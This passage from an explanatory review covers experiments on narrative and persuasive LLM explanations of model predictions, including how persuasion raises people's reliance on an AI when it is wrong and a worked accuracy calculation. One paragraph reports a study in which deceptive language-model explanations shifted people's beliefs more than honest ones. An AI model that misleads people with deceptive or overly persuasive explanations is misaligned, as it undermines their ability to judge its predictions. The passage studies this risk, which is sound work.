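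Some of the text could have raised readers' trust without explaining anything. The prompt asked GPT-5.6 Sol to include relevant improvements in accuracy and to present the plots as support for human decisions. One explanation, for a heatmap of a circuit board, therefore included an earlier study's finding that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' defect detection from 82% to 93%. That is a good reason to trust heatmaps in general, but a reader could accept it without being able to interpret this one.

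The participants may not have been typical end users. The researchers excluded people with doctorates, but 59% of the participants reported using AI explanation tools at least once a week. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all the attention and honesty checks.

### Following the model when it is wrong

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether narratives lead to better decisions. Its 320 participants predicted whether students had passed a class or whether people in the census data had a high income. Each person made 20 decisions and saw GPT-4o's prediction every time. A quarter saw only the prediction. The others also saw GPT-4o's reasons, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. GPT-4o was explaining its own predictions, not describing SHAP scores, so the experiment is evidence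 about the effect of prose rather than of attribution.

The explanations didn't significantly change how often people were right, but people followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with none. In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong.

A short calculation shows how people can follow an AI more often without becoming more accurate. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, and people follow it in a share *r*₁ of the cases where it is right and *r*₂ of those where it is wrong, their accuracy on a yes-or-no question is

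$$p\,r_1+(1-p)(1-r_2)$$

Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time, and people follow it 85% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. Their accuracy is 71.5% (59.5% from following right answers plus 12% from rejecting wrong ones). If an explanation raises the follow rates to 88% and 67%, people follow the AI more often overall (81.7% instead of 77.5%), but their accuracy stays at 71.5% (61.6% plus 9.9%) because the additional wrong answers they accept offset the additional right ones.

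Persuasive writing didn't help people outperform the AI. About 30% of people who saw only the prediction were more accurate than the AI, compared with 31% of those given neutral reasons and 23% and 24% of those in the two persuasive groups. These differences weren't statistically significant. People learned after every decision whether they had been right, which should have discouraged them from trusting the AI too much. A bank employee, by contrast, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

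*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested narratives about SHAP scores on language models rather than people. Across 2,730 judgements about a household's electricity forecasts, the narratives didn't improve accuracy on any of five tasks. They also made the language models worse at flagging unreliable forecasts for unusual data. These results are a reason to run the same test on people, who might react differently.

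Earlier experiments with people had similar results. Lukassen and colleagues report that a 2021 study by Jesus and colleagues found people made less accurate decisions with LIME or SHAP explanations than with the raw data alone. Deliberately false explanations may be even worse. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones did. A bank therefore can't rely on its employees or applicants to notice when a narrative is wrong.

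### Why the results differ

Some explanations improve decisions. Truss and colleagues cite experiments by Senoner and colleagues in which heatmaps helped experts find manufacturing defects and interpret medical images. In Kim and colleagues' experiment on photographs with captions, however, people learned almost nothing from saliency maps. The tasks probably explain the difference. An inspector can examine the part of a circuit board that a heatmap highlights, but someone who has to work out whether a network relied on a caption can't check the answer by looking at the photograph.

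An employee reading a SHAP score for a loan applicant can check the income figure, but she can't tell from the application whether the model gives income the right amount of weight.

Results also depend on the comparison group. Truss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a combined analysis of earlier studies) that found explanations improve people's performance. Marusich and colleagues cite one that found explanations often don't help more than the AI's prediction alone. Both findings can be true if the benefit comes mainly from the prediction. In the apartment experiments, for example, people with any version of the model did better on ordinary apartments than people without it, but seeing the model's weights didn't make their estimates more accurate.

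Audience mostly affects how much people like the explanations. In the surveys by Martens and colleagues, 80% of the public felt more confident in their understanding with stories, but only 39% of data scientists did. Yet 92% of the data scientists expected stories to help a general audience. They may have needed the stories less themselves because they could read the plots, or at least believed they could.

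In most of these experiments, people act as users of a model, not as applicants who were refused because of its prediction. An employee can reject a bad prediction, but an applicant who relies too much on an explanation may spend years making a change that doesn't help. To test explanations for applicants, researchers could show some people the scores under the two lending rules and others the one-line programs, then ask whether a higher income alone would be enough for approval. Singh and colleagues left such a study to future work, and the Anchors rules in Hase and Bansal's experiment are only a rough substitute for full programs.
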